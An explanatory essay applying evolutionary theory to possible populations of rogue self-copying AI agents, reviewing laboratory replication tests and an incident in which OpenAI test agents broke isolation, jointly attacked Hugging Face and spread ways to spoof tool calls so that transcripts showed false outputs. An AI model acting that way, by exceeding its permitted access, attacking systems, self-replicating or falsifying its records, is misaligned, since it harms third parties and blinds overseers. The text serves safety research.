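# How populations of rogue AI agents could become more fully Darwinian over time

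## Self-copying AI agents and the conditions for natural selection

An AI agent is a computer program in which a trained model, today usually a large language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It can run commands, write files, send messages or rent a server. A rogue agent is one that operates without the permission or control of any person responsible for it. If a rogue agent copied itself to other machines and its copies did the same, they would form a population. AI safety researchers usually call this autonomous replication and adaptation, which Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control.

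Populations of self-copying things can evolve by natural selection under certain conditions. Variants that leave more offspring become more common, and over many generations this can build complex adaptations, such as eyes, that nobody designed. A population that can evolve in this way is called Darwinian, and philosophers of biology treat this as a matter of degree. Marginal populations meet the conditions only weakly, while paradigm populations meet them strongly enough for selection to build complex adaptations. It is not known where escaped AI agents would start on that range, or whether they would move along it. As of mid-October 2026, there is no known case of a self-sustaining population of rogue agents, so the evidence comes from evolutionary theory, experiments on digital evolution, and laboratory tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves.

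### The parts of an agent

To say that an agent "copies itself" is ambiguous, because an agent has several parts and a copy need not carry all of them.

| Part | What it is | What may happen to it at copying |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model | The copy may carry the file, download it again from a public site, run a different model, or call a model on somebody else's server |
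| Harness | The code, tools and standing instructions that turn a model into an agent | It travels as ordinary files, which parent or copy can rewrite |
| Prompt | The text that opens a run and sets the task | It travels as text and is very easy to change |
| Notes | Text or files that an agent writes and that a later copy can read | They travel only if the parent includes them |
| Accounts | Logins, access keys and means of payment | The copy may share the parent's or need its own |
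| Machines | The rented or seized computers on which everything runs | They cannot travel: each copy needs a new machine or a share of an old one |

The weights of a large model can exceed a terabyte, whereas the harness, prompt and notes of a simple agent may take up only a few small files. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this difference matters for agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a small set of text files and an open-source framework that calls a language model. Current frontier models would find it hard to steal their own weights and run them elsewhere. An OpenClaw-like agent needs to copy only the text files, but it depends on a model that somebody else runs.

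What an agent copies also determines what its copies can inherit. A commenter under *Personality self-replicators* notes that an agent of this kind can freely change its prompt, and can switch models or harnesses almost as easily, but probably cannot do much useful retraining of its weights if it is to use frontier models. Lasting differences between such agents would then be mostly in their text and choice of model. An agent that carries its own weights could also pass on differences in those weights, but it would have to move far more data.

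### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the American geneticist Richard Lewontin gave what became the standard short statement of the conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents in some of the traits that vary (inheritance). Those differences must also affect how many offspring the members leave (differences in reproduction). None of these conditions depends on genes, cells or life, so biologists and philosophers have applied them to viruses, whole insect colonies and computer programs.

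Copying alone does not produce natural selection. The agents must also differ in traits that their copies inherit and that affect how fast they multiply. In a simple invented example, 100 rogue agents have the same weights, but 90 run harness A and ten run harness B, which wastes less time between tasks. In each round, an agent with harness A makes one working copy, an agent with harness B makes two, and no agent disappears. Every copy keeps its parent's harness, so the A agents double each round and the B agents triple. After five rounds there are 2,880 A agents and 2,430 B agents. B's share has risen from 10% to about 46%, and it passes half in the sixth round. If B's share is *p* in one round, it is 3*p*/(2 + *p*) in the next, where 2 + *p* is the average growth factor of the whole population.

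Now change one assumption at a time:

- All 100 agents run harness A. Five rounds produce 3,200 identical agents. The population is 32 times as large as before and has not evolved at all.
- Both harnesses are present, but each agent makes one copy per round whichever harness it runs. B's share stays at 10%.
- B agents again make two copies to the A agents' one, but each new copy picks its harness at random from a public store in which one harness in ten is a B. B's share still stays at 10%, because the extra copies that B agents make are no more likely than any other copies to run B.

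In all of these cases, agents still copy themselves at full speed, but selection changes nothing. Even in the original version, selection only acts on two harnesses that were there from the start. To keep adapting, a population needs a continuing supply of new heritable differences, such as copying errors, changes agents make to their own code, or additions to their notes.

Ordinary malicious software can copy itself but evolves very little on its own. Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine without human input for decades. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices that knocked large parts of the internet offline in 2016, ran on routers and cameras with different kinds of chip, but people had to create the variants. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied Mirai, explains that each new kind of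 chip required human work, at minimum recompiling the program.

Other technologies fit the same description more loosely. In *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, the theoretical biologist alexwasburne notes that humans have long replicated tools, with obsidian blades giving rise to knives, swords and scalpels. AI agents may differ in that the same agent might both make the copy and devise the change that the copy inherits. An agent's ability to copy itself does not establish that this will happen or that the changes will last.

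### What replication tests have shown

Apart from an experiment by Zhou and Freeman on notes passed between generations, published tests measure whether an agent can produce a working copy of itself and, in some cases, whether that copy can produce another.

The first widely reported result came in December 2024 from Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai. They put two openly available models in harnesses and instructed each to replicate. One was from Meta, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other was from Alibaba, with 72 billion. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the Meta model produced a separate, functioning copy in five of ten trials and the Alibaba model in nine of ten. One scenario had the agent copy itself and set up the copy to do the same, a cycle that could in principle continue indefinitely. Ten trials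 per model is a small sample, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the work when the news appeared. Because the researchers told the models to replicate, the result is evidence of ability but not much evidence about whether a model would try this unprompted.

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reported more cautious results from RepliBench, a set of tests for autonomous replication. The tests cover four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. Across 86 tasks, the frontier models of the time succeeded at many components but did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly. The institute added that the models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and maintain access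 afterwards. It also warned that a model could pass every component test and still fail at the whole sequence. This gap between doing the steps and completing the sequence is still the main finding for small models.

By May 2026 some agents could complete the chain in a laboratory. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, placed agents in a network of vulnerable computers. An agent succeeded if it broke into another machine unaided and left a running model there, together with a copy of its harness and prompt. The results varied a good deal by model:

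| Model directing the attempt | Weights installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (122 billion parameters) | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion parameters) | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |

The highest figure comes from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself. If that model went on to copy itself, it would do so with Qwen's abilities, and presumably with a success rate closer to Qwen's. In Lewontin's terms, the offspring would resemble the parent in harness and prompt but not in weights, which accounted for most of the parent's skill.

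Palisade Research also found that a successful copy can attack a new target and produce a further copy. A self-sustaining population needs this ability, but it is far from sufficient. Each copy must also leave, on average, at least one working copy before it stops running. That would take about three attempts per copy at a success rate of 33%, and about seventeen at 6%. These are rough calculations from laboratory rates, and real networks would be harder to attack. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, pointed out that Palisade had planted the weaknesses deliberately, and compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every newly hacked machine would attract attention. However, success on the task rose from 6% to 81%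 within twelve months for Anthropic's frontier models, according to an expert cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

O'Reilly's objection about size is one reason for the interest in smaller models, which Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examined in a study published on 12 October 2026. They asked whether a replicator could run on cheap household devices instead of in data centres. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The types ranged from small hobbyist boards to server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, so the result is more about versatility than about cheap devices. The team also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55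 each. Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or roughly 34,000 a day. That is very slow for an agent that has to reason through a long task, and Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to need days to double in number.

A separate experiment tested the chain of replication on a network of eight emulated Android devices that were deliberately made trivial to break into. Tom's Hardware reports that an agent directed by GLM-5.2, an openly available model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. No other openly available model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but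 failed to make meaningful use of this option.

GLM-5.2 therefore did not reproduce in this experiment, and the small models it left behind had not shown that they could continue the chain. Switching off the one server would presumably have ended the spread, whereas Zhou and Freeman worry about a replicator with no central point to switch off. Bailey also told Engadget that the talk of self-replication was "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because the researchers used sharding, which means splitting one model over several machines. Sharding matters when applying evolutionary theory, which requires some way of counting parents and offspring, because fifteen TV boxes that jointly run one model look more like one member of a population than fifteen.

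The critics' main point is that no small model has yet replicated itself from end to end on the kind of cheap device that Zhou and Freeman have in mind. Models that can reliably complete the sequence do not fit on such hardware, and models that do fit make mistakes when they have to put the steps together. The restriction to cheap devices matters, because Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of Palisade's attempts, running on an A100, a data-centre processor that devices such as televisions do not have.

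Experts disagree about how long the gap will last. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on their simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The same article quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University as saying that the likelihood of autonomous spread is unknown but "not zero". Zhou and Freeman's forecast seems reasonable as an extrapolation of test scores, but the tests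 used a network with trivial defences, and a wild population would also have to survive people's attempts to remove it.

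## Minimal, marginal and paradigm Darwinian populations

Lewontin's conditions are a yes-or-no test that a great many things pass. The cells of a worker ant differ slightly from one another, divide at different rates and pass on their mutations. The HIV particles in an infected person also vary, multiply at different rates and pass on their differences. Yet HIV can evolve resistance to one drug after another, while the ant's cells remain ant cells. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished marginal from paradigm populations to explain contrasts of this kind in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Three critics, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Kim Sterelny and the evolutionary biologist David Queller, examined the scheme closely in a 2011 symposium of the same title, and Godfrey-Smith replied to each.

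### The three grades

Godfrey-Smith's minimal concept covers any population that meets Lewontin's three conditions, which he reads permissively. For example, inheritance may be loose. Average height can rise in a population even if no two members are ever the same height, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members.

Differences in the speed of reproduction also count. Suppose the cells of one bacterial strain divide every 40 minutes and those of another every 20. Every cell leaves exactly two offspring, but after two hours one slow cell has become 8 cells and one fast cell 64. Lewontin's statement, read strictly, misses this case because the number of offspring does not vary. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, had already argued that problems with age structure show that the usual short statements are idealizations.

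Godfrey-Smith also defines reproduction broadly. He counts the new plants that grow from a strawberry plant's runners as offspring, though some botanists call this growth because the new plants are genetic copies of the old one. He argues that selection can act on the new plants if they vary, differ in how many further plants they produce and pass on their differences. If reproduction required genetic novelty, bacteria would hardly ever reproduce. A parent doesn't have to contribute matter to its offspring either. A retrovirus such as HIV causes an infected cell to build new virus particles out of the cell's own materials, and Godfrey-Smith still counts retroviruses among the paradigm cases. He does require that one can tell which individuals came from which, and roughly where one individual ends and another begins.

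Paradigm populations have further features, and much of the book is about identifying them. Sterelny describes the book as partly an essay on evolvability, a population's capacity for rich evolutionary change.

A marginal case is different from a minimal one. In Godfrey-Smith's usage, a case is marginal when it is doubtful whether the minimal conditions hold at all, often because nobody can say with confidence what the members are or which of them are parents. A worker ant's cells are a minimal case because they clearly meet the conditions but lack the potential for much change. Some acacia trees grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree. The acacias and the ants each have offspring, but a tree with its ants is not the offspring of an earlier tree with its ants, except perhaps in a marginal sense. Sterelny distinguishes the terms when he suggests that a population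 of wolf packs could be a very marginal case at one time, a clear but minimal case at another and a paradigm case at a third.

Dennett uses "marginal" more loosely, for any position well away from the paradigm cases. The looser sense suits populations of escaped agents better, since they could fall short of the paradigm either because their members are hard to count, like fifteen TV boxes that jointly run one model, or because their members are easy to count but give selection little to act on. Counting matters even in a graded scheme. *Bivalent Selection and Graded Darwinian Individuality* argues that Godfrey-Smith's account still assumes that selection is all-or-nothing, and so does not force biologists to give up the idea that a population has a whole number of members at any time.

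### Shifting frequencies and building new traits

The grades matter because selection can have two different results, and Godfrey-Smith distinguishes a kind of explanation for each in his replies. A distribution explanation starts from a set of existing variants and explains why some are common and others rare. An origin explanation explains how a population came to contain a certain kind of individual at all. The example of two harnesses in the previous section needs only a distribution explanation.

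Selection can indirectly explain the origin of new traits. Although it only sorts variants that mutation has already produced, it changes which variants are likely to appear next. Suppose a population has a million births per generation, and a useful new trait requires two changes, each of which occurs by chance in one birth in a million. If the first change is fatal on its own, both must occur in the same birth. The chance of that is one in a trillion per birth, so it would happen about once in a million generations.

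Now suppose that the first change is slightly useful by itself. Selection spreads it until every member of the population has it. The second change then occurs in about one birth per generation, and that individual already has the first. Selection has made the combination about a million times more likely, although it produced neither change. Evolving an eye or an immune system takes a long series of such steps.

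The example also shows that several things have to go right. Offspring must keep the first change until the second appears, new changes must continue to appear, and the intermediate stages must be viable. If any of these conditions fails, the frequencies of existing types in the population may still change. If a mutation makes one of a worker ant's cells divide faster, that cell's descendants can become more common in the ant, but the line ends when the ant dies.

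### The five measures

Godfrey-Smith places populations in an imaginary space according to their scores on five measures, each of which can be thought of as running from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What a high score means | Biological example | Low-scoring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (H) | Offspring reliably resemble their parents | HIV, which passes on small differences reliably | Early self-copying molecules that lost improvements to copying errors as fast as they gained them |
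| Variation (V) | Members differ in many ways that offspring can inherit | The branches of an old oak, which have gathered different mutations over centuries | A stretch of DNA that is identical in every member |
| Reproductive competition (α) | One member's reproduction reduces that of others | Neighbouring trees in a forest | Possums on two hills in Canberra that seldom meet because the city lies between them |
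| Continuity (C) | Small changes in a member make only small changes in its reproductive success | Eyes, if slightly sharper vision brings a slight advantage | Single letters of DNA, which have four possible states and nothing in between |
| Intrinsic dependence (S) | Differences in reproduction come from the members' own features | Inherited resistance to malaria | Two very similar animals, one of which happens to die in a lightning strike |

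The effect of a low score depends on the measure. As Queller explains, a population with no fidelity can undergo selection, but the next generation does not respond to it. With no continuity, the population may change in ways not clearly related to what selection favoured. With no intrinsic dependence, any change comes from chance or from selection on some other trait.

Fidelity matters most for traits with many parts. If a trait depends on 100 parts and each part passes correctly to the offspring 99% of the time, only about 37% of offspring inherit all of it. At 99.9% per part, about 90% do.

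Selection can change the frequencies of types without reproductive competition, but under competition the success of one type drives out the others. In the two-harness example, there are enough machines for every agent. After twenty rounds the slower A agents make up only about 0.3% of the population, but they still number about 94 million. If there were machines for only 100 agents, and chance decided after each round which 100 survived, the shares would change at about the same average rate, but the expected number of A agents after twenty rounds would be less than one.

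A population can evolve by the minimal standard even when intrinsic dependence is low, because location can vary, affect reproduction and be inherited. A possum usually lives near its birthplace, so possums in a favourable valley tend to have offspring there, and the population as a whole shifts towards the better ground. Godfrey-Smith argues that not much more can come of this. The population can move across the landscape, but it does not acquire new kinds of possum.

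The paradigm cases lie near the corner where all five scores are high, but a higher score is not always better, most clearly for fidelity. If every copy were perfect and no new variation came from anywhere else, selection would spread the best of the existing types and then produce no further change. Copying errors supply new variants, but they also destroy existing adaptations. The best level of fidelity is somewhere between the extremes and depends on the other sources of variation, such as sexual recombination in animals and plants.

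Queller defends these scores as tools for thinking. They are not measurements, and Godfrey-Smith accepts that the quantities are hard or even impossible to measure. The scores describe populations, not single members. Burian, in a review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, observes that Godfrey-Smith treats populations as conceptually prior to the individuals that compose them. So examining a single agent, however capable, cannot show how Darwinian a group of agents is.

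### How the members reproduce

Godfrey-Smith adds three measures of reproduction, mainly for things whose parts can themselves reproduce:

- **Bottleneck:** how far each new individual starts from a narrow stage, such as a single fertilized egg, so that a change at that stage can reach the whole body.
- **Germ line:** how far reproduction is the job of specialized parts, such as the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm.
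- **Integration:** how far the parts depend on one another and work as a single unit.

Humans score high on all of these measures, and buffalo herds score low. Dennett notes that, on this view, humans resemble oaks in important ways that they do not resemble aspens. Aspens that look like separate trees may have grown from one connected root system, without each starting anew from a seed as an oak does from an acorn.

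The scheme also covers scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses, which rely on something else's machinery to reproduce. Queller took Godfrey-Smith to mean that scaffolding makes a population less Darwinian. He objected that cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and need the foreign parents to raise their young, but nobody would call them marginal for that reason. Godfrey-Smith replied that he had never held the view. HIV, for example, is both scaffolded and a paradigm case. Scaffolded reproduction is fragile, because it stops when the scaffold disappears, but scaffolding does not weaken evolution while the scaffold is there. By the same reasoning, an agent's dependence on a model that runs on somebody else's server would not by itself make its population marginal.

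### Hard cases

The cells in a human body have plenty of variation. Godfrey-Smith estimates about 1.8 new mutations per cell division, based on a genome of about six billion letters and an error rate of about three in ten billion per letter at each division. Two cells whose common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago would differ at about 144 places, because each line has gathered about 72 mutations of its own. Inheritance is also very reliable, so these cells do well on both H and V.

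Cells in a healthy body score low on α and S. α is reduced because the cells do not compete as their free-living ancestors did. S is low because only germ-line cells can contribute to the next generation of bodies, and in many animals a cell's place in the early embryo determines whether it belongs to the germ line. A mutation that makes a skin cell divide faster gives it more descendants in the skin but none among the eggs or sperm. The single-celled ancestors were Darwinian individuals in their own right, and Godfrey-Smith calls the weakening of selection among their descendants de-Darwinization.

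When a buffalo herd grows and splits in two, it is unclear whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have. If we say that only the buffalo have, one could argue that a new human is likewise nothing more than cells reproducing with a certain organization. The graded scheme does not require us to decide. A new herd starts with many animals instead of passing through a bottleneck, breeding is not confined to a specialized few, and the members are only loosely integrated. Herds therefore form at best a very marginal Darwinian population, which is compatible with the buffalo in them being clear Darwinian individuals.

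Differences in reproduction can be entirely accidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes two types of plant and two kinds of soil, one of which contains lead that harms both types equally. By chance, one type lands mostly on the poisoned soil, so the other leaves more seeds. The resulting change in frequencies is drift, not selection. Another random scattering could reverse it, so such changes do not accumulate in a consistent direction. Likewise, rapid growth in one line of agents would not be evidence of selection if that line had happened to find a group of unprotected servers.

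The line between accidents and intrinsic differences is not always clear. Bourrat (2016), in *Explaining Drift from a Deterministic Setting*, built an account of drift on Godfrey-Smith's analysis, and Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives a case in which that analysis needs refining. Two organisms are equally susceptible to a disease, but only one catches it. It burns fat fighting the illness, and the two end up with different numbers of offspring. Body fat is an intrinsic property, but the difference in offspring still results from bad luck. Bourrat therefore counts a difference in reproduction as selection only if the property behind it is invariable as well as intrinsic. In practice, one has to ask how a member of the population came to have its advantage as well as whether the advantage is internal to it.

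A population's grade indicates how readily it could acquire new complex traits, not how dangerous it is. The harm it can do now depends on its abilities, its numbers and what it attacks. Prions, for example, are misfolded proteins that cause other proteins of the same kind to misfold. Godfrey-Smith considers them a very dubious case of reproduction, since they reshape proteins that already exist, but he calls the results, which include mad cow disease, "medically disastrous". The Mirai botnet did great damage although people had to write its variants. Oaks reproduce in much the same way as the paradigm cases but pose no threat.

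### Disputes about the scheme

One dispute is about what makes a group of individuals a population. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (Matthewson 2015) defends and develops the claim that reproductive competition is a core attribute of populations that can undergo paradigmatic natural selection. Matthewson agrees with Godfrey-Smith that other attributes matter too, and takes the missing one from the biologist Alan Templeton's notion of exchangeability. Roughly, two organisms are exchangeable if either could take the other's place.

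Two groups can compete without forming a single evolving population. Wheat and weeds, for example, compete for the same soil and reduce each other's reproduction. An AI agent and an ordinary computer virus might compete for the same server in much the same way. Queller reads α as partly a matter of replaceability, so two lineages do not belong to the same population if one could never displace the other. Sterelny regards α as a placeholder for something more complicated, because a single number hides the structure of competition within a population. In a forest, a tree competes with its neighbours, which compete with their own neighbours, but trees a kilometre apart hardly affect one another.

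Sterelny also resists giving intrinsic features special importance. A dam is not part of a beaver, yet beavers that built better dams presumably left more offspring, and dam-building evolved as improvements gradually accumulated. He suggests that why offspring resemble their parents matters more than whether the trait is internal. Improvements have little scope to accumulate if offspring resemble their parents only because both happen to live in the same place, and much more if the parents actively make and maintain the relevant surroundings.

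Godfrey-Smith's reply concentrates on cases such as the ants and acacias. He proposes a co-evolutionary origin explanation, in which two populations evolve separately, each as part of the other's environment, and together produce a combination that neither could produce alone. This explains the acacias well but is less helpful for the beavers, where only one population builds anything. Sterelny's amendment seems to fit that case better.

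Bourrat's main argument is that two opposing views of inheritance are each right about a different question. Godfrey-Smith holds that evolution by natural selection does not need perfect copying, whereas the replicator view, which Richard Dawkins made famous, treats evolution as competition among things that pass on their structure with very high fidelity. Bourrat agrees that perfect inheritance is unnecessary when selection acts alongside mutation, drift and migration, which he calls the contextual perspective. His pure perspective considers what selection does by itself. If offspring differ from their parents, then mutation, a distinct process, is at work as well as selection. Inheritance must therefore be perfect at some level in a population where selection is the only process.

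Bourrat's argument is sound if one accepts his definition of mutation, but it has limited bearing on whether a population can build new traits. A pure Darwinian population has no mutation, so selection eventually uses up the initial differences. Bourrat grants that Godfrey-Smith's approach is quite successful at identifying the populations in which selection can produce complex adaptations.

Sterelny's defence of replicators is harder to dismiss. He accepts that selection can work on loosely inherited traits, but conjectures that all feasible cases of rich evolution depend on high-fidelity inheritance, which itself depends, directly or indirectly, on replication. Godfrey-Smith's examples show only that evolution without replicators is possible in principle. Sterelny adds that Godfrey-Smith's scheme could easily accommodate this point by stipulating that high values of H depend on replication.

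The same material can also score as highly or barely Darwinian depending on what one counts as a member of the population. Queller argues that genes fit the five measures well, and he avoids the problem of where one gene ends and the next begins by treating single letters of DNA as the individuals. Godfrey-Smith replies that each population would then contain only four possible types. Once all four had appeared, nothing new could arise, and selection within the population could explain only how common each type was. Continuity would hardly make sense, and intrinsic dependence would fall, because a letter's success depends so much on the letters around it.

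Dennett, the most favorable of the critics, considers the spatial picture the book's most valuable contribution because it lets biologists treat borderline cases as real and important without deciding which side of a line they fall on. A drawing can show only three measures, usually assuming the others are high, but further drawings can show any other three. Dennett complains that the picture has too few dimensions. He would add one that runs from material to purely formal copying, and another from differential reproduction to differential persistence.

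Dennett and Godfrey-Smith nearly agree about formal copying. Dennett imagines a couple, Herb and Alice, whose genomes are sequenced and then combined by a computer as sexual reproduction would combine them. A laboratory builds the resulting DNA and places it in an egg, which develops into a child, Hal. Godfrey-Smith accepts that Hal is their offspring. He denies only that this makes reproduction in general a matter of transmitting information. For him, it matters only that structure in the parents reappears in the offspring, by whatever route.

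Dennett and Godfrey-Smith disagree more about persistence. Dennett compares the early history of life to a university's student body, which keeps some characteristics and changes others as students arrive and leave, without producing a second student body. He suggests that before anything could copy itself accurately, chemical systems that only lasted or grew could have preserved new features and prepared the way for others. Godfrey-Smith accepts that persistence can have this effect but says its link to novelty is weaker than reproduction's. Dennett objects that Godfrey-Smith gives no grounds for this claim, and Godfrey-Smith does not address the objection in his reply.

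A variant with a million copies has a million places where the next useful change could occur, compared with just one for a variant that only survives. But one may be enough if the survivor can revise itself deliberately rather than rely on random mutation. An agent that ran for months and kept rewriting its own notes could change a great deal without reproducing.

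## Where the first escaped populations would stand

There is no escaped population to study, so any estimate of where one would start has to use imagined cases. The estimate depends heavily on how the copies are made. In the first case, a few hundred copies of one open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download) are running on machines they have broken into. Each can make further copies, but every new copy has to work out for itself how to get tools, accounts and a stable place to run. The table below calls these improvising copies. In the second case, a central fleet, one copy starts all the others, which are its workers, and repairs or replaces them when they fail. In the third case, mixed agents from several developers have escaped separately and have different weights and harnesses.

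The scores are judgements, and other people could reasonably move many of them up or down a step. They are in words because numbers between 0 and 1 would look more precise than the judgements are.

| Measure | Improvising copies | Central fleet | Mixed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (H) | Near 1 for weights, low for the rest: each copy builds its own set-up | High, but workers resemble the centre's files and not a parent worker | Uneven: high for agents that carry their weights, low for those that must find a new model or account |
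| Variation (V) | Near 0 in weights, low overall: set-ups differ, but copies inherit few of the differences | Near 0: repairs erase any differences | High: weights, harnesses and tools all differ |
| Reproductive competition (α) | Low while machines are plentiful | Near 0: workers make no copies that could crowd out others | Low at first, and doubtful later if the agents need different machines |
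| Continuity (C) | Low to middling: rewording a prompt may change little, but one wrong start-up command can end a line | No useful score: changes in a worker do not affect its copying | Low: no series of small steps leads from one developer's model to another's |
| Intrinsic dependence (S) | Low: success depends mostly on which machines an agent happened to reach | Near 0: the centre decides which workers to start | Middling: some models are much better at copying, but luck and access also matter |

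### Copies that improvise

The improvising copies score near 1 for fidelity in their weights because a computer can copy a file exactly and check the result against the original. This high fidelity contributes almost nothing to selection, because every member has the same weights and so a copy resembles its parent no more than it resembles any other member. A copy that downloads the model again from a public site, instead of copying its parent's weights, would also lose any changes the parent had made by retraining.

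The agents' set-ups differ, but these differences would fade too quickly for selection to act on them. Suppose one agent has written a good installation script and leaves 20% more copies than average. If its copies mostly start from scratch, they might keep a twentieth of that advantage, so they would leave 1% more copies than average, and their own copies 0.05% more. If each generation instead kept nine-tenths of the advantage, descendants would still leave about 7% more copies than average after ten generations, which would give selection time to act on the script.

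Luck would also hide most of the effect of a better set-up. Suppose that one agent lands on a network with 40 weakly protected machines, another lands on a network with two, and each tries every machine once. At a success rate of 33%, as in some of Palisade's tests, the first would make about 13 copies on average and the second about 0.7. A harness that raised the success rate to 40% would increase either number by about a fifth, whereas the difference in location changes the number of copies twentyfold. Skill could explain some of the difference in location, since a harness that searched more widely would find networks with many weakly protected machines more often. A copy can also inherit its parent's location, but as with the possums, that only moves the population to better locations.

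### Central fleets and mixed agents

The central fleet may be the most capable of the three, because its workers do not have to work out how to copy themselves. It is also the least Darwinian. If a worker finds a faster way to do its job, the next worker does not benefit unless the centre changes the files it uses to start new workers. The centre might well do that, but then the fleet improves because one agent revises its plans. A whole fleet might count as a single member of a larger population, a possibility covered in the discussion of fleets that act as one.

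Mixed agents have the variation that the other two cases lack, and the wide range of success rates in Palisade's tests suggests that this variation matters for copying. But different agents may not form a single population. Two agents that need the same kind of server might be exchangeable in the sense used in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, even if different developers trained their models. It is harder to see how an agent that needs a data-centre processor could replace one that runs on a television box.

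Competing for the same resource would not make two types of agent one evolving population, just as it does not make wheat and weeds one. The ecologist David Tilman's rule, which alexwasburne applies to AI tools, is that when species compete for the same limiting resource, the one that can replicate at the lowest level of that resource wins. If agents lived on stolen money, for example, type X agents might need $40 a day each to keep up their numbers, and type Y agents $10. As the agents multiplied, each one's share would fall. Below $40, X agents would die out faster than they copied themselves, but Y agents would keep increasing until the share reached $10, so Y would win.

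Competition between escaped agents is also not enough for evolution. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) argues that competition between models can favour those that track more of the distinctions that matter for their tasks, but it explicitly assumes heredity, variation and selection among lines of models. A mixed population of agents would clearly have variation. Heredity is more doubtful, because better models would come mainly from developers, who do not build them from whichever escaped agents have left the most copies.

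### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

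The incident is the closest real parallel to several hundred improvising copies, because the agents acted far outside their instructions and about 95% of those in the attack were instances of one internal research model. They were not an escaped population, though, since they ran on machines that OpenAI provided.

The agents do not seem to have reproduced. OpenAI launched them in batches, and the number of agents on the message board rose as further batches started on 10 and 11 July. An agent stopped running when it submitted an answer, used up its budget, crashed or was shut down from outside. In their account of the main events, Wijk and colleagues do not describe any agent starting another. That is only weak evidence that none did, because self-copying was not among the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI to investigate.

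The agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems, but they don't seem to have reproduced there. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle its datasets. One agent wrote a small script to control these workers, which fetched new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. The commands came from agents that were still running elsewhere, so the script was more like a runner from one of Godfrey-Smith's strawberry plants than a new plant.

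Whether anything was inherited is harder to judge, because the agents passed a good deal to one another. About ten hours after one agent had set up the main message board, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget asked for its notes. The older agent posted an encoded file of findings and current projects, which the newcomer used to avoid repeating work. The newcomer later sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. The older agent had not created the newcomer, so this looks like inheritance only in the everyday sense of a bequest. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the older agent was still running later that day, when it tested a technique that other agents had found.

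A resemblance between two agents does not show that one got something from the other. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which no other agent used. About five hours later a second agent, apparently independently, had the same idea, and its mailbox received messages. The two agents probably had the same weights and certainly faced the same crowded board, which may be why they arrived at the same solution. The first clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came later, when an agent inspected another agent's new mailbox and created its own on the same pattern.

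Fidelity is hard to measure when copies improvise, because a parent and its copy might write nearly identical installation scripts even if only the weights passed between them. To show that copies inherit anything more, researchers would have to find that copies resemble their own parents more than they resemble other agents with the same weights in similar surroundings.

The agents' techniques come closer to a Darwinian population than the agents themselves do. One group of agents developed ways to "spoof" tool calls, so that the transcript showed a false output or a command that had not run. At least three agents seem to have managed this before a method spread. One stopped running about 22 seconds after succeeding, and the other two do not seem to have published easy-to-use code. A later agent posted a reusable package on the afternoon of 9 July, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents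 had spoofed a tool call. Others extended the method, and on 11 July new versions appeared that could hide the real output completely. In the end, about 7% of the transcripts contained spoofed calls.

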